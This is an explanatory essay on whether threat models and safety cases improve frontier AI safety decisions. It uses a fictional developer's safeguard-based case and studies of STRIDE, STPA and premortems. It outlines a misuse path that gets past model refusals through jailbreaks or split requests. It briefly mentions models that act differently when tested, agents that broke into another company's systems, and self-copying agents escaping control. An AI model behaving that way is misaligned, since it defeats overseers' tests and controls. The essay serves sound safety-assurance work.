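# Does building threat models and safety cases improve AI safety decisions?

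## What threat models and safety cases are and which decisions they serve

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, repeatedly have to decide whether a model is safe enough to keep training, to let their own staff use, or to release to the public. Since 2023 a growing number have published rules for these decisions, and the rules draw on two kinds of written analysis. A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what would stop it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Threat models come from computer security, and safety cases from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where regulators ask for them. Structured modelling is an umbrella term for building threat models, safety cases and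 the numerical risk models that sometimes accompany them.

Building threat models and safety cases takes skilled people's time and can delay a release, so it matters whether they improve decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases to AI developers but concedes that there is little empirical evidence that they work, even in industries that already use them, and that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, which is some evidence, but people who use a method every day are not its most neutral judges.

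### From a threat to an argument

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes threat models as plausible pathways through which frontier systems (the most capable ones of the day) may result in catastrophic harm. A threat model is more specific than a category such as "cyberattack", because the developer also writes down who the attacker is, what the attacker already has, and what happens at each step. The developer can then ask what a model would have to be able to do to help someone complete those steps. Google DeepMind sets its danger thresholds this way. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, and defines a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of capabilities that a model needs to cause harm by such a path. Developers then test for those capabilities, so they will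 probably not test for a path they overlooked at the start.

Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as having four parts: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. In their invented example, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope covers a model open to anyone with a free online account, and it allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, plus a certain amount of further training. Once the model has improved beyond that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case. They offer the example as a sketch and don't claim that a real case like it would be sufficient.

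A safety case differs from an ordinary report on safety testing in two ways. First, it concerns outcomes, so the developer must explain why running the best available tests or following its own policy makes the system safe enough, not just show that it did so. Second, the developer bears the burden of proof, because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly calls for a defensible argument that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An early proposal, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), also covered decisions to train a system. In that proposal, the central claim of a safety case is that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

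A developer uses a threat model to set out what must not happen and a safety case to argue that it won't. Something could stop an attack at each step of a threat path, and most claims in the safety case are that something does stop it at a particular step.

### A release decision

Alder, a fictional developer, has a new model that is very good at programming and finding security flaws. Companies want to use it to check their own systems. With its safeguards switched off, the model broke into Alder's practice networks with little human help. Alder plans to sell access online, with safeguards meant to stop low-skilled attackers (people who can run an existing tool but could not write one) from using the model to break into company networks. Alder's chief executive has to decide whether to release the model now, release it with changes, or hold it back.

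One path in Alder's threat model runs as follows.

1. An attacker opens an account with a stolen payment card.
2. The attacker gets past the model's refusals with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, or by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests.
3. The model finds a flaw in a company's public-facing server and writes code that exploits it.
4. The attacker runs the code, tells the model what came back, and follows its directions to other machines on the network.
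5. The attacker copies the company's files, locks the originals and demands a ransom.

Identity checks might stop this at step 1, and refusals and filters might stop it at steps 2 and 3. Account monitoring might catch it during step 4. The target company's own defences apply from step 3 on.

The easiest safety case to write is one based on inability, meaning the model could not do the harm even if someone tried to make it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a template in November 2024 for arguing this about offensive cyber capabilities. Alder cannot use it because its own tests showed that its model could do the harm. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to reach this point, and wrote that cases for more dangerous systems would have to rest on effective safeguards, or on reasons to believe the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm.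 Alder relies on safeguards. Three claims support its top claim, which is that the model, on Alder's own service and with the listed safeguards switched on, does not make it significantly more likely that low-skilled attackers will break into company networks.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards block nearly all requests that would help with a break-in, including disguised ones. | A report by outside testers who spent two weeks trying to get such help. | The testers knew more jailbreaks than a low-skilled attacker and had longer to try, so an attacker would do no better. |
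| When someone does get through, staff close the account before the break-in is complete. | A drill in which employees posed as attackers. | The drill followed the threat path at a realistic speed, so staff would catch real attackers at the same point. |
| Whatever help still leaks out is no more useful than free tools already online. | A trial in which novices attacked a practice network, some with the safeguarded model and some with public tools only. | The novices resemble the attackers in the threat model, and the practice network resembles a real company's. |

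This is the claims-argument-evidence layout. A claim is what the developer asserts, evidence is the facts or test results it offers in support, and the argument is the reason for thinking that the evidence establishes the claim. Practitioners usually draw it as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. Most companies could fill in the claims and evidence from papers they already have. The argument takes more thought, and it can fail even when every test result is accurate. For example, if attackers share working jailbreaks on a forum, a low-skilled attacker can copy one, so the testers' greater skill no longer shows that an attacker would do worse than they did.

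The other common layout is Goal Structuring Notation. It holds much the same content but calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions", and it has separate symbols for context and assumptions. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues on AISI's site, lists open problems including which notation suits AI better, how to word the top claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. Alder's top claim shows why the wording is hard, since it includes the word "significantly" and Alder has attached no number to it.

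### Writer, red team and decision-maker

The same AISI post has a diagram of how a safety case should move through an organisation. A writer sends the case to a red team, a group whose job is to attack it. The red team either rejects the case and returns it with feedback, or approves it and passes it to a decision-maker. The decision-maker then either returns it to the writer with feedback, or accepts it and makes the decision. One body sometimes holds two of these roles, as when a regulator both reviews a case and grants the licence.

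At Alder, a safety engineer writes the case, colleagues from another team and an outside firm act as the red team and look for flaws in it, and the chief executive decides. Suppose the red team objects to the drill because the monitoring staff knew it was coming. The engineer reruns the drill at night without warning, and an alert sits unread for nine hours. The case goes back to the engineer, and the diagram doesn't specify what she does next. She can weaken the claim to fit the evidence, or she can get Alder to change its monitoring. The red team might approve the case either way, but only changing the monitoring makes a break-in less likely.

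AISI's diagram of the loop also, oddly, has no arrow for abandoning the release. Rejection always leads back to the writer, so a chief executive who is set on releasing can keep asking for a better case until one passes. This may be just a simplification in a diagram for a blog post, but real procedures can also lack that option.

The post's examples include decisions much smaller than a launch. An engineering team might consult a safety case when deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank. If someone posts a jailbreak on social media, an incident team might check the case from the model's launch to see whether existing safeguards already deal with it.

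### Who writes them now, and for which decisions

By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies for their most capable models. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The threat models they most often share are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU. They are not safety cases, because they apply to all of a company's frontier models. A safety case concerns a single system and also has to justify the policy's thresholds.

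Among the big developers, Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. The report contains the threat models, the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and a judgement on whether the benefits justify that risk. Internal experts draft it and others criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on any resulting development or deployment plans. This process is close to AISI's loop, but the reports follow a calendar rather than the release schedule. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that a model in internal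 use poses significantly greater risks, the analysis is due within 30 days, by which time its staff may have been using the model for weeks.

Anthropic also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each danger threshold, in effect a safety case, though it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its previous policy required a similar "affirmative case" about the risks of models with goals of their own, once a model crossed a certain threshold in automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. But ruling this out had become so hard and subjective that the company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

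OpenAI has moved towards safety cases by name. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to writing down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. If the remaining risks are acceptable, the model may go on to further development, internal use or deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026, after its agents had broken into another AI company's systems.

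OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, concerns an earlier decision, whether to continue training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. It still describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines leave out internal and external deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches the public.

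### What would count as an improvement

Whether any of this helps comes down to three questions. Did people learn something? Did the decision change? Was the changed decision better?

Alder's unread alert illustrates the difference between them. Its managers had believed that staff closed suspicious accounts within minutes, so they learned something. The decision may or may not change. Alder could postpone the launch by three weeks and have software suspend such accounts automatically, or it could launch as planned and promise to investigate. If it postpones, whether that is the better decision depends on facts outside the document: how many attackers would have used the gap, how many of them the automatic suspension will stop, and how many honest security engineers it will lock out in the middle of their work.

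A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. A decision can change even when nobody has learned anything. For example, a long, well-organised safety case may persuade a board to approve a release it would otherwise have postponed. Critics in other industries have long accused safety cases of giving false assurance, which is greater confidence in safety without good evidence that the system is safer. The three questions also call for different evidence. An engineer's report that writing the case was useful is evidence about learning, while a record of postponed launches is evidence about decisions if the analysis caused the delays. Showing that decisions were better requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise, which developers seldom have.

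It also matters whether a benefit comes from the process or the document. The process is the work of building a model or case, including the discussion, searching and testing that it prompts. The document is the written result, which people who did not build it can read. Alder found its nine-hour gap through the process, because a colleague asked an awkward question and an engineer repeated a drill. The people who built the case know how close Alder came to launching with the gap, but the chief executive may not, because the finished case may reduce the episode to one reassuring sentence about automatic suspension. An incident team a year later, which took no part in the work, has only the document to go on.

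Some of the advantages that Buhl and colleagues list in their 2024 paper come from building the argument, and others come from the finished document. People tend to find flaws in the reasoning while they are building the argument. Afterwards, a decision-maker who does not know the system well can use the document to understand why a test result matters. Buhl and colleagues divide the costs in a similar way, between managing risk and keeping records and arranging them into an argument. They count risk management as an extra cost only for developers who were not already doing it to a high standard, and they suggest that templates would make the documentation cheaper. A template might have given Alder a row for its monitoring drill, but the red team still would not have learned from it that the staff knew about the drill in advance.

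## How systematic threat listing finds dangers, and how many it misses

Alder found out about its unread alert because a colleague happened to ask whether the monitoring staff had known about the drill in advance. A threat analysis is an attempt to rely less on such luck. People go through the system piece by piece with a fixed set of questions and write down what could go wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly on ordinary software, where it is easier to check which threats the analysts found and which they missed.

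### The steps of a threat analysis

Most methods have roughly the same five steps: draw the system, walk through each part with prompts, list the threats, rank them, and assign a response to each. The best-known method is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for its own products and named after the initials of six kinds of threat. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes the procedure and tests it.

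The drawing is a data flow diagram, which shows the people and organisations outside the system, the programs that run inside it, where it stores data, and how data moves between them. Engineers who discuss a system from memory will probably talk most about the parts they work on, and drawing a diagram makes them account for the rest. Alder's engineers, for example, have to draw a line from the customer support desk to the account database, and one of them may notice that a support agent can reopen a suspended account after a phone call. They also write down their assumptions at this point, such as that nobody can read the traffic between customers and the service. If an assumption is wrong, they will later discard real threats.

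Next, the analysts use STRIDE's fixed scheme to identify which kinds of threat apply to each part of the diagram. They check a running program for all six kinds, stored data and data flows for three (tampering, information disclosure and denial of service), and an outside person or organisation for two (spoofing and repudiation). Alder's account-monitoring software is a running program, so its engineers would have to consider all six.

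| Kind of threat | What it means | A question about Alder's account monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another user or program. | Could an attacker work through an honest customer's account, so that staff suspend the wrong person? |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or software without permission. | Could an attacker edit the logs that the monitoring software reads? |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something. | Could a customer plausibly claim that he never sent the suspicious requests? |
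| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information. | Could a customer find out which patterns set off an alert? |
| Denial of service | Someone makes a resource unavailable. | Could an attacker set off thousands of false alerts and bury the real one? |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access they should not have. | Could an ordinary customer get the lighter monitoring that Alder gives to trusted security firms? |

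The question about false alerts would probably come up in any decent brainstorm, but the one about repudiation might not, because it only matters weeks later, when a customer threatens to sue over a closed account. Prompts make people consider dull possibilities, which is useful if some of them are real and wastes time if none are.

For the third step, STRIDE has a catalogue of 12 "threat trees", in which each kind of threat branches into more specific ones. The analyst decides which of these apply and writes a short scenario for each, describing who does what and how someone could prevent or detect it. Writing down what an insider actually does, rather than just agreeing in a meeting that insiders are a worry, may reveal a path that nobody had thought through or show that there isn't one.

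Analysts usually rank threats after listing them, but they can also consider risk from the start. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether an attack was feasible. Those who left risk until last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The approaches did not differ in productivity or in how soon participants found the high-priority threats. The number of threats listed is therefore a poor measure of an analysis for a developer mainly worried about catastrophic harm.

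Finally, the analysts assign each threat a response and someone to carry it out. This step takes the least analysis, but it can expose a gap that people would miss in discussion. Everyone at Alder might agree that someone should read the night-time alerts, but not notice that nobody works that shift until they have to write a name next to the task.

### Recall and precision

An analysis can miss real threats or include unreal ones. Suppose Alder's service faces 20 real threats. Its engineers list ten threats, but only eight are real, because Alder's existing defences make the other two impossible. Recall is the share of the real threats that the engineers found, which is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Precision is the share of the listed threats that are real, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

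Listing an unreal threat wastes some of Alder's staff time before someone crosses it off, but missing a real one may do far more harm, because nobody will build a defence against it. Recall is also much harder to measure. Anyone who knows the system can check the ten entries, but calculating recall also requires knowing that there are 20 real threats, and in practice nobody knows that. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between independent lists to estimate how many threats remain unfound. Experimenters have mostly either written an answer key in advance or pooled what several groups found, and the results mean different things depending on the method.

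### STRIDE with an answer key

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied 57 master's students in computer science over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. After three lectures and a four-hour supervised session, they had about ten days to finish the work at home, and it counted towards their grade. Two of the researchers wrote an answer key listing which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied to the system, marked the reports independently, and settled their few disagreements by discussion.

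The average team spent 25 person-hours. It found 21 real threats, overlooked 39, and listed 5 that were not real. On average, 81% of the threats a team listed were real (precision), and teams found 36% of the real threats (recall). The ten teams varied widely. One found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Two strong teams pull the average up, and a mid-ranked team found only about a quarter of the threats.

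Scandariato and colleagues found no relation between the hours a team spent and the number of real threats it found, which suggests that lack of time doesn't explain the omissions. They also looked for specific threats that teams consistently missed in the two categories with the most omissions, and found none. Their impression was that the size of the catalogue overwhelmed the students. It lists 20 specific threats for denial of service alone, and in that category the teams overlooked almost three times as many threats as they found.

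In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. They drew much larger diagrams and spent about 74 hours per team, yet average recall was 0.31 and precision 0.76. Only one expert marked these reports. A later paper, *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), reports that the original study's values are close to those of more recent work on STRIDE, so the low recall is probably not specific to one course.

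The markers counted a threat as real only if they could match it to an entry in the STRIDE catalogue, so they would have counted a genuine danger missing from the catalogue as a mistake. The recall of 0.36 therefore measures how fully the students used a checklist they had in front of them. Their recall of all the real threats to the publishing system was probably lower.

The study also had no group that worked without STRIDE, so we can't tell whether the students would have done worse by simply talking. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from the third year, when the teams wrote security requirements both before and after the analysis. Before it, all four teams neglected authentication, which is how the system knows who someone is, and assumed that some login mechanism existed, even though the assignment explicitly covered the topic. After it, they considered how customers could tell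 the real site from a fake one, and required hard-to-guess passwords and login sessions that expire. They also considered what would happen if an access rule failed, and added second layers of defence.

This is weak evidence that STRIDE caused the improvement, because there were only four teams and people often do better on a second attempt at a task. Scandariato and colleagues offer it as a starting point for a proper experiment. But the additions are the kind STRIDE should produce, since a student who has to answer a question about spoofing for every outside user can't easily keep assuming that login needs no analysis.

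### Fault trees, failure modes and control loops

STRIDE is a method for finding attacks. Safety engineers, who also worry about accidents, have older methods with different starting points, and the starting point partly determines which dangers they find.

In fault tree analysis, an engineer begins with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer begins with each component, asks how it could fail, and works forwards to the consequences. In the newer systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the engineer treats the system as a set of control loops, in which one part gives commands to another and receives feedback, and asks when each command could be unsafe and what could cause this.

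This matters for Alder's unread alert. The monitoring software detected the suspicious account, the alert went to the right inbox, and the button for suspending accounts worked. An engineer checking each component for failures might have found none. With STPA, the engineer would take the command "suspend this account" and ask what could make someone give it too late. The answer is that nobody reads the inbox at night, which doesn't involve a broken component.

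Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared the three methods in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly assigned the students to three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of possible collisions. This produced nine reports, three for each method. The researchers counted each report's software safety requirements, which state what the software must or must not do to be safe.

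| Method | Average recall | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |

STPA did best, and the differences in recall were statistically significant. But Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no answer key, so they calculated recall as a share of the three methods' combined output. The figures therefore don't account for requirements that every group missed.

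The three averages also add up to exactly 1. This would happen if no two methods ever led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe for groups studying the same train door. It would also happen if the researchers added up the lengths of the three lists without removing duplicates, which seems more likely. In that case, three perfect analyses would have scored one third each. The figure of 0.443 therefore shows that the STPA lists were longer, not that STPA found 44% of the dangers, and it can't sensibly be compared with the 0.36 for STRIDE.

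The third column is more informative, because several methods can cover the same type of requirement, such as one about a missing input or a wrong output. STPA still scores highest there, but FMEA's score is close. STPA took about a third longer than fault trees but yielded nearly twice as many requirements, so the students spent less time per requirement. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did not measure precision, and some of the additional requirements may have been wrong or trivial.

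### Threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command

*The Battle for New York*, a study by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues from the 2018 USENIX Security conference, followed working professionals who used threat modelling on their own systems. Unlike students who find threats to an imaginary newspaper, they could act on what they found. They worked at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the computer systems of the city government's 143 departments, agencies and offices, and which had not used threat modelling before.

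The researchers taught a method from military planning called Center of Gravity. A participant writes down the objective of the work and identifies the one asset that everything else depends on. The participant then lists what that asset needs to function, what could make each of these things fail, and who or what could exploit the failure, and finally plans defences. Of the organisation's 67 employees, 25 completed the study. They took a one-hour class, then each applied the method to their own job in an individual session with a researcher. This took 37 minutes on average.

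The participants came up with 147 defensive measures. They judged 33% to be new, 31% to be improvements on something the organisation already did, and 36% to be sufficiently in place already. Two senior leaders who reviewed the 25 plans thought that 24 would probably address the threats in question and that 16 were detailed enough to carry out at once. Twelve participants said they had understood something about their systems that they had never considered. One of them, an administrator without a technical role, realised the implications of anyone being able to open a shared drive and an internal wiki. Seven other participants said the method merely rearranged ideas they already had.

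The follow-up is more unusual. Within a week of the sessions, six participants had turned a wall of their main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, and the leadership later made it a formal procedure. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 said that they had put at least one of their own measures into practice. After 120 days, the organisation had adopted eight categories of new controls, and Stevens and colleagues had records for three of them:

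- It required a second login step for 80 accounts. Attackers who tried to take over five privileged accounts got as far as that step and failed there.
- It installed sensors on 1,331 machines that nobody had been monitoring. Staff used them to detect and respond to 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of which counted as critical.
- It invited outside researchers to attack one of its web services for 24 hours. They found three unknown vulnerabilities, and the organisation fixed them.

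These results bear on all three questions about improvement, because people learned something, the organisation acted on it, and at least some of the actions stopped attacks. The five accounts are the best evidence, because the attackers failed at a step that did not exist before the study. The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret, because an organisation that puts sensors on more than a thousand previously unmonitored machines will detect attacks on them, whatever its reason for choosing those machines. The lead engineer for the sensors thought that all 541 could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but no one can say how many would have.

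The study's weakness is that it had no comparison group. An expert spent up to an hour asking each participant what could go wrong in their job, and participants knew from the start that the organisation intended to use the findings. Another method, or an hour of attentive questions with no method, might have worked just as well. Several of the measures were also standard advice. Security staff with an average of nearly 15 years' experience had surely heard of a second login step. Stevens and colleagues consider it a finding in itself that the organisation had complied with the applicable standards and still had not taken these measures. Perhaps the sessions partly gave people a reason and an occasion to press for things they already half knew they needed, which would be a benefit, but a different one from discovering unknown threats. The study also did not measure recall, so nobody knows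 what the 25 participants overlooked.

### Why people do not notice what is missing

There is some evidence that analysts don't know even roughly how much they have missed. If they did, low recall would be less of a problem, because they could keep looking or warn the person who makes the decision.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people tree diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, and varied how the trees presented the problem. Suppose a tree has branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and so on, with a last branch for everything else. If someone removes the fuel and ignition branches, those causes now belong under "everything else", so a careful reader should give that branch a much higher probability. The main result was that people were quite insensitive to what had been left out.

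Adding detail to the tree had only small effects on people's judgements, but splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. For example, Alder's threat model might have five rows for different jailbreaks and one for stolen staff passwords, only because the person who wrote it specialises in jailbreaks. The chief executive would then be likely to overestimate the danger of jailbreaks relative to that of stolen passwords. She also probably wouldn't notice if the model had no row for bribed employees.

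The STRIDE students seem to have had the same difficulty. They rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, but when Scandariato and colleagues discussed the results with them at the final exams, the researchers got the impression that the students had not realised how many threats they had missed. Teams that rated the threat-finding step as harder tended to find more threats, with a rank correlation of 0.81. One explanation is that teams start to find the work hard only once they see how many threats there are. With ten teams, this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason for Alder not to be reassured when an engineer reports that the threat analysis went smoothly.

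One popular remedy is the premortem, in which the members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and each write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein promoted the technique in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. People usually argue for it by citing his claim there that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. His source, *Back to the Future* (1989) by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, contains no such result. It found that people gave more reasons for an event when they took the outcome as certain. Whether they looked back on the event or forward to it made little difference by itself. The experiment is evidence about the length of the list but not about its recall or precision, because it did not measure whether the reasons were correct.

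Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested premortems more directly in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it, such as listing its pros and cons. This could help if people trust an incomplete threat tree too much. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment did not establish whether participants had found the flaws that would actually have made the plan fail. Running a premortem before anyone has seen the threat list takes little effort, and people who have not yet seen the tree can't mistake it for a complete list of threats. So far, the case for doing this rests more on that reasoning than on the experiments.

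### From student projects to frontier AI

The students found a third of the threats, but that share can't be assumed to hold for AI developers, whose engineers know their systems far better than a student knows a newspaper's after reading about it for a few days. Developers can also bring in outside specialists. However, the students had 7.5 hours of lectures, while most practitioners have at most two hours of training in threat modelling, according to a Microsoft report cited by Scandariato and colleagues. In New York, the leaders' ratings of the participants' work did not depend significantly on experience or education, though a sample of 25 could only have revealed a large effect.

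The systems differ more than the people do. STRIDE's catalogue lists ways to harm a system or the data in it. A customer who signs in to Alder's service under his own name, pays with his own card and asks for help to break into a hospital isn't spoofing or tampering. Alder mainly worries about people using the system to harm others, and an engineer could follow every STRIDE prompt without listing that danger. The engineer could also miss harm that a model causes without being asked. For dangers like these, people building a threat model have to invent much of the catalogue themselves, as METR did when it worked out how AI agents might copy themselves and operate beyond anyone's control. STPA looks like a better starting point because it doesn't require an attacker or a broken part, but the Stuttgart students tested it on doors, brakes and collision warnings, whose behaviour engineers can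 specify fairly completely.

Nobody can list everything a large AI model can do. In a data flow diagram of a newspaper, the box for the billing program represents a known list of functions. The box for Alder's model represents abilities that its developers discover by testing, and users may find better prompts after the release and get more out of it than the testers did. Even a perfectly thorough analyst can therefore miss a threat that depends on an ability nobody has found yet.

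Feedback is also scarcer for threat models of rare catastrophes. New York City Cyber Command could look at its logs after 120 days because people attack a city's computers constantly. But if a catastrophe might happen once in several decades, the 120 days after the analysis will almost certainly be quiet, however good the analysis was. A developer can learn from more frequent, less serious events, such as jailbreaks or blocked attempts at fraud, but it then has to assume that whoever finds the common threats is also good at finding the rare ones.

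One practical lesson that does seem likely to carry over is to use more than one team. In the STRIDE study, teams that spent more hours did not get better results, but results differed hugely between teams, and the teams did not all miss the same threats. If two teams each found 36% of the threats and their omissions were independent, their combined list would contain 59% of the threats, and three teams would reach 74%. The omissions would not be independent at an AI company, because colleagues read the same papers and have the same products in mind. Developers' published policies already concentrate on the same few dangers. The second team should therefore come from elsewhere and write its own list before seeing the first one.

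## How writing out a safety argument exposes hidden assumptions

Two teams at Alder might list most of the ways someone could misuse the new model, but the chief executive could not tell from the list whether the defences work. To judge that, Alder has to argue from its test results to its top claim, and the argument will depend on hidden assumptions, which nobody has written down or checked. An engineer looks for them by asking, at each step, what else has to be true for the step to work.

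### Taking Alder's top claim apart

Alder's top claim is that its safeguarded model does not make low-skilled attackers significantly more likely to break into company networks. This rests partly on the claim that the safeguards block nearly all harmful requests.

The engineer starts at the top and asks whether attackers could still get the help they need even if the safeguards work as described. Suppose the safeguards block 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests. An attacker with a script that rewords and resends a request will get an answer after about a thousand attempts, which might take an afternoon. Blocking nearly all requests is therefore reassuring only if something stops repeated attempts, and at Alder only the account monitoring does that. But an attacker who splits the job into harmless-looking requests may get past both the filters and the monitoring, since both check for requests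 that are suspicious on their own. Alder had been counting them as two separate defences, and it now has to show that the monitoring will still flag someone who gets past the filters.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call a statement like this a side-claim. It is attached to a step in the argument and must be true for the claims below that step to establish the claim above it.

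The next step down goes from the testers' report to the claim about safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend splitting such a step into a claim about "something measured" and a claim about "something useful". Alder's measured claim is that outside testers got help with 2 of 40 break-in requests in two weeks, and its useful claim is that low-skilled attackers will get hardly any help.

Their example of what can go wrong in between comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, so it counted the bullet holes in those that returned from missions. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engine 1.11, so the fuselage seemed to need the armour. But the count left out the planes that had not returned. Planes could evidently survive many hits to the fuselage but tended to crash after heavy damage to the engine, so the statistician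 Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes. Alder could make the same mistake with its monitoring records. They might show that staff closed the accounts of all 300 people who asked for help with a break-in, but they would cover only the people Alder noticed.

The engineer writes down what must be true for the testers' result to support the useful claim. The first four rows of her table follow *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which works through a case for an invented AI service much like Alder's.

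| What has to be true | How it could be false at Alder | What Alder can do |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble what attackers would ask. | All 40 concern getting into a network, and none concerns what to do once inside. | Ask people who investigate real break-ins to add requests. |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those at launch. | Engineers loosened a filter after trial customers complained about refusals. | Repeat the test on the release version. |
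| The testers are at least as able, equipped and motivated as attackers. | The testers earned the same daily fee whether or not they succeeded. | Pay for success and repeat the test. |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use. | The model recognises tests and refuses more strictly in them. | Make the tests harder to recognise, and compare them with real use after launch. |
| Nobody finds a much better jailbreak after launch. | Someone posts one in the second month. | Nothing that would settle it before launch. |

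The assumption about the testers' effort can be tested. Alder may already have some evidence, because the testers logged their hours. If both of their successes came in the last three days, they were still improving when the contract ended, and two weeks was too short. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer plot, for each tester, the number of requests the model has answered against the time spent evading safeguards. They also propose paying testers large sums for success and letting them search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might. Suppose Alder reruns the test on these terms for six weeks, and the testers get help with 11 of the 40 requests, mostly through a single jailbreak bought on a forum. The engineer's claim would then be wrong, even though the original report it was based on was accurate.

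No test before launch can show that nobody will find a better jailbreak afterwards. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a service whose safeguards suddenly stop working and estimate how long the risk takes to pass the developer's limit. With their example settings, it takes three months. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it no longer has to assume that the safeguards will hold, but it still has to assume that it will notice when they fail and act in time.

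Alder can't copy this answer because the three months depend on attackers needing weeks or months to do serious harm. Clymer and colleagues say that even a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone do it in a few days. Someone who wants to lock a company's files could use a new jailbreak the same night. Alder would need to respond within hours, or tell the chief executive that it can't.

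### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, which would look like this at Alder:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. A customer has posted a screenshot of the model writing a working attack.
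- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The testers' log is missing four days.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. The log is complete and accurate, but people on a daily fee tell us little about people who hope for a ransom.

Undercutting defeaters are probably the easiest to miss, since an engineer can check every fact in the report without finding one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 paper on driverless vehicles and similar machines, notes that engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly, because they all question their own arguments as they work. When an engineer resolves a doubt without writing it down, her colleagues can't see how she resolved it or disagree with her reasoning.

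Bloomfield and Rushby describe Assurance 2.0, a method that formally includes defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong). It combines a positive view of the case, a negative view and an examination of the remaining doubts.

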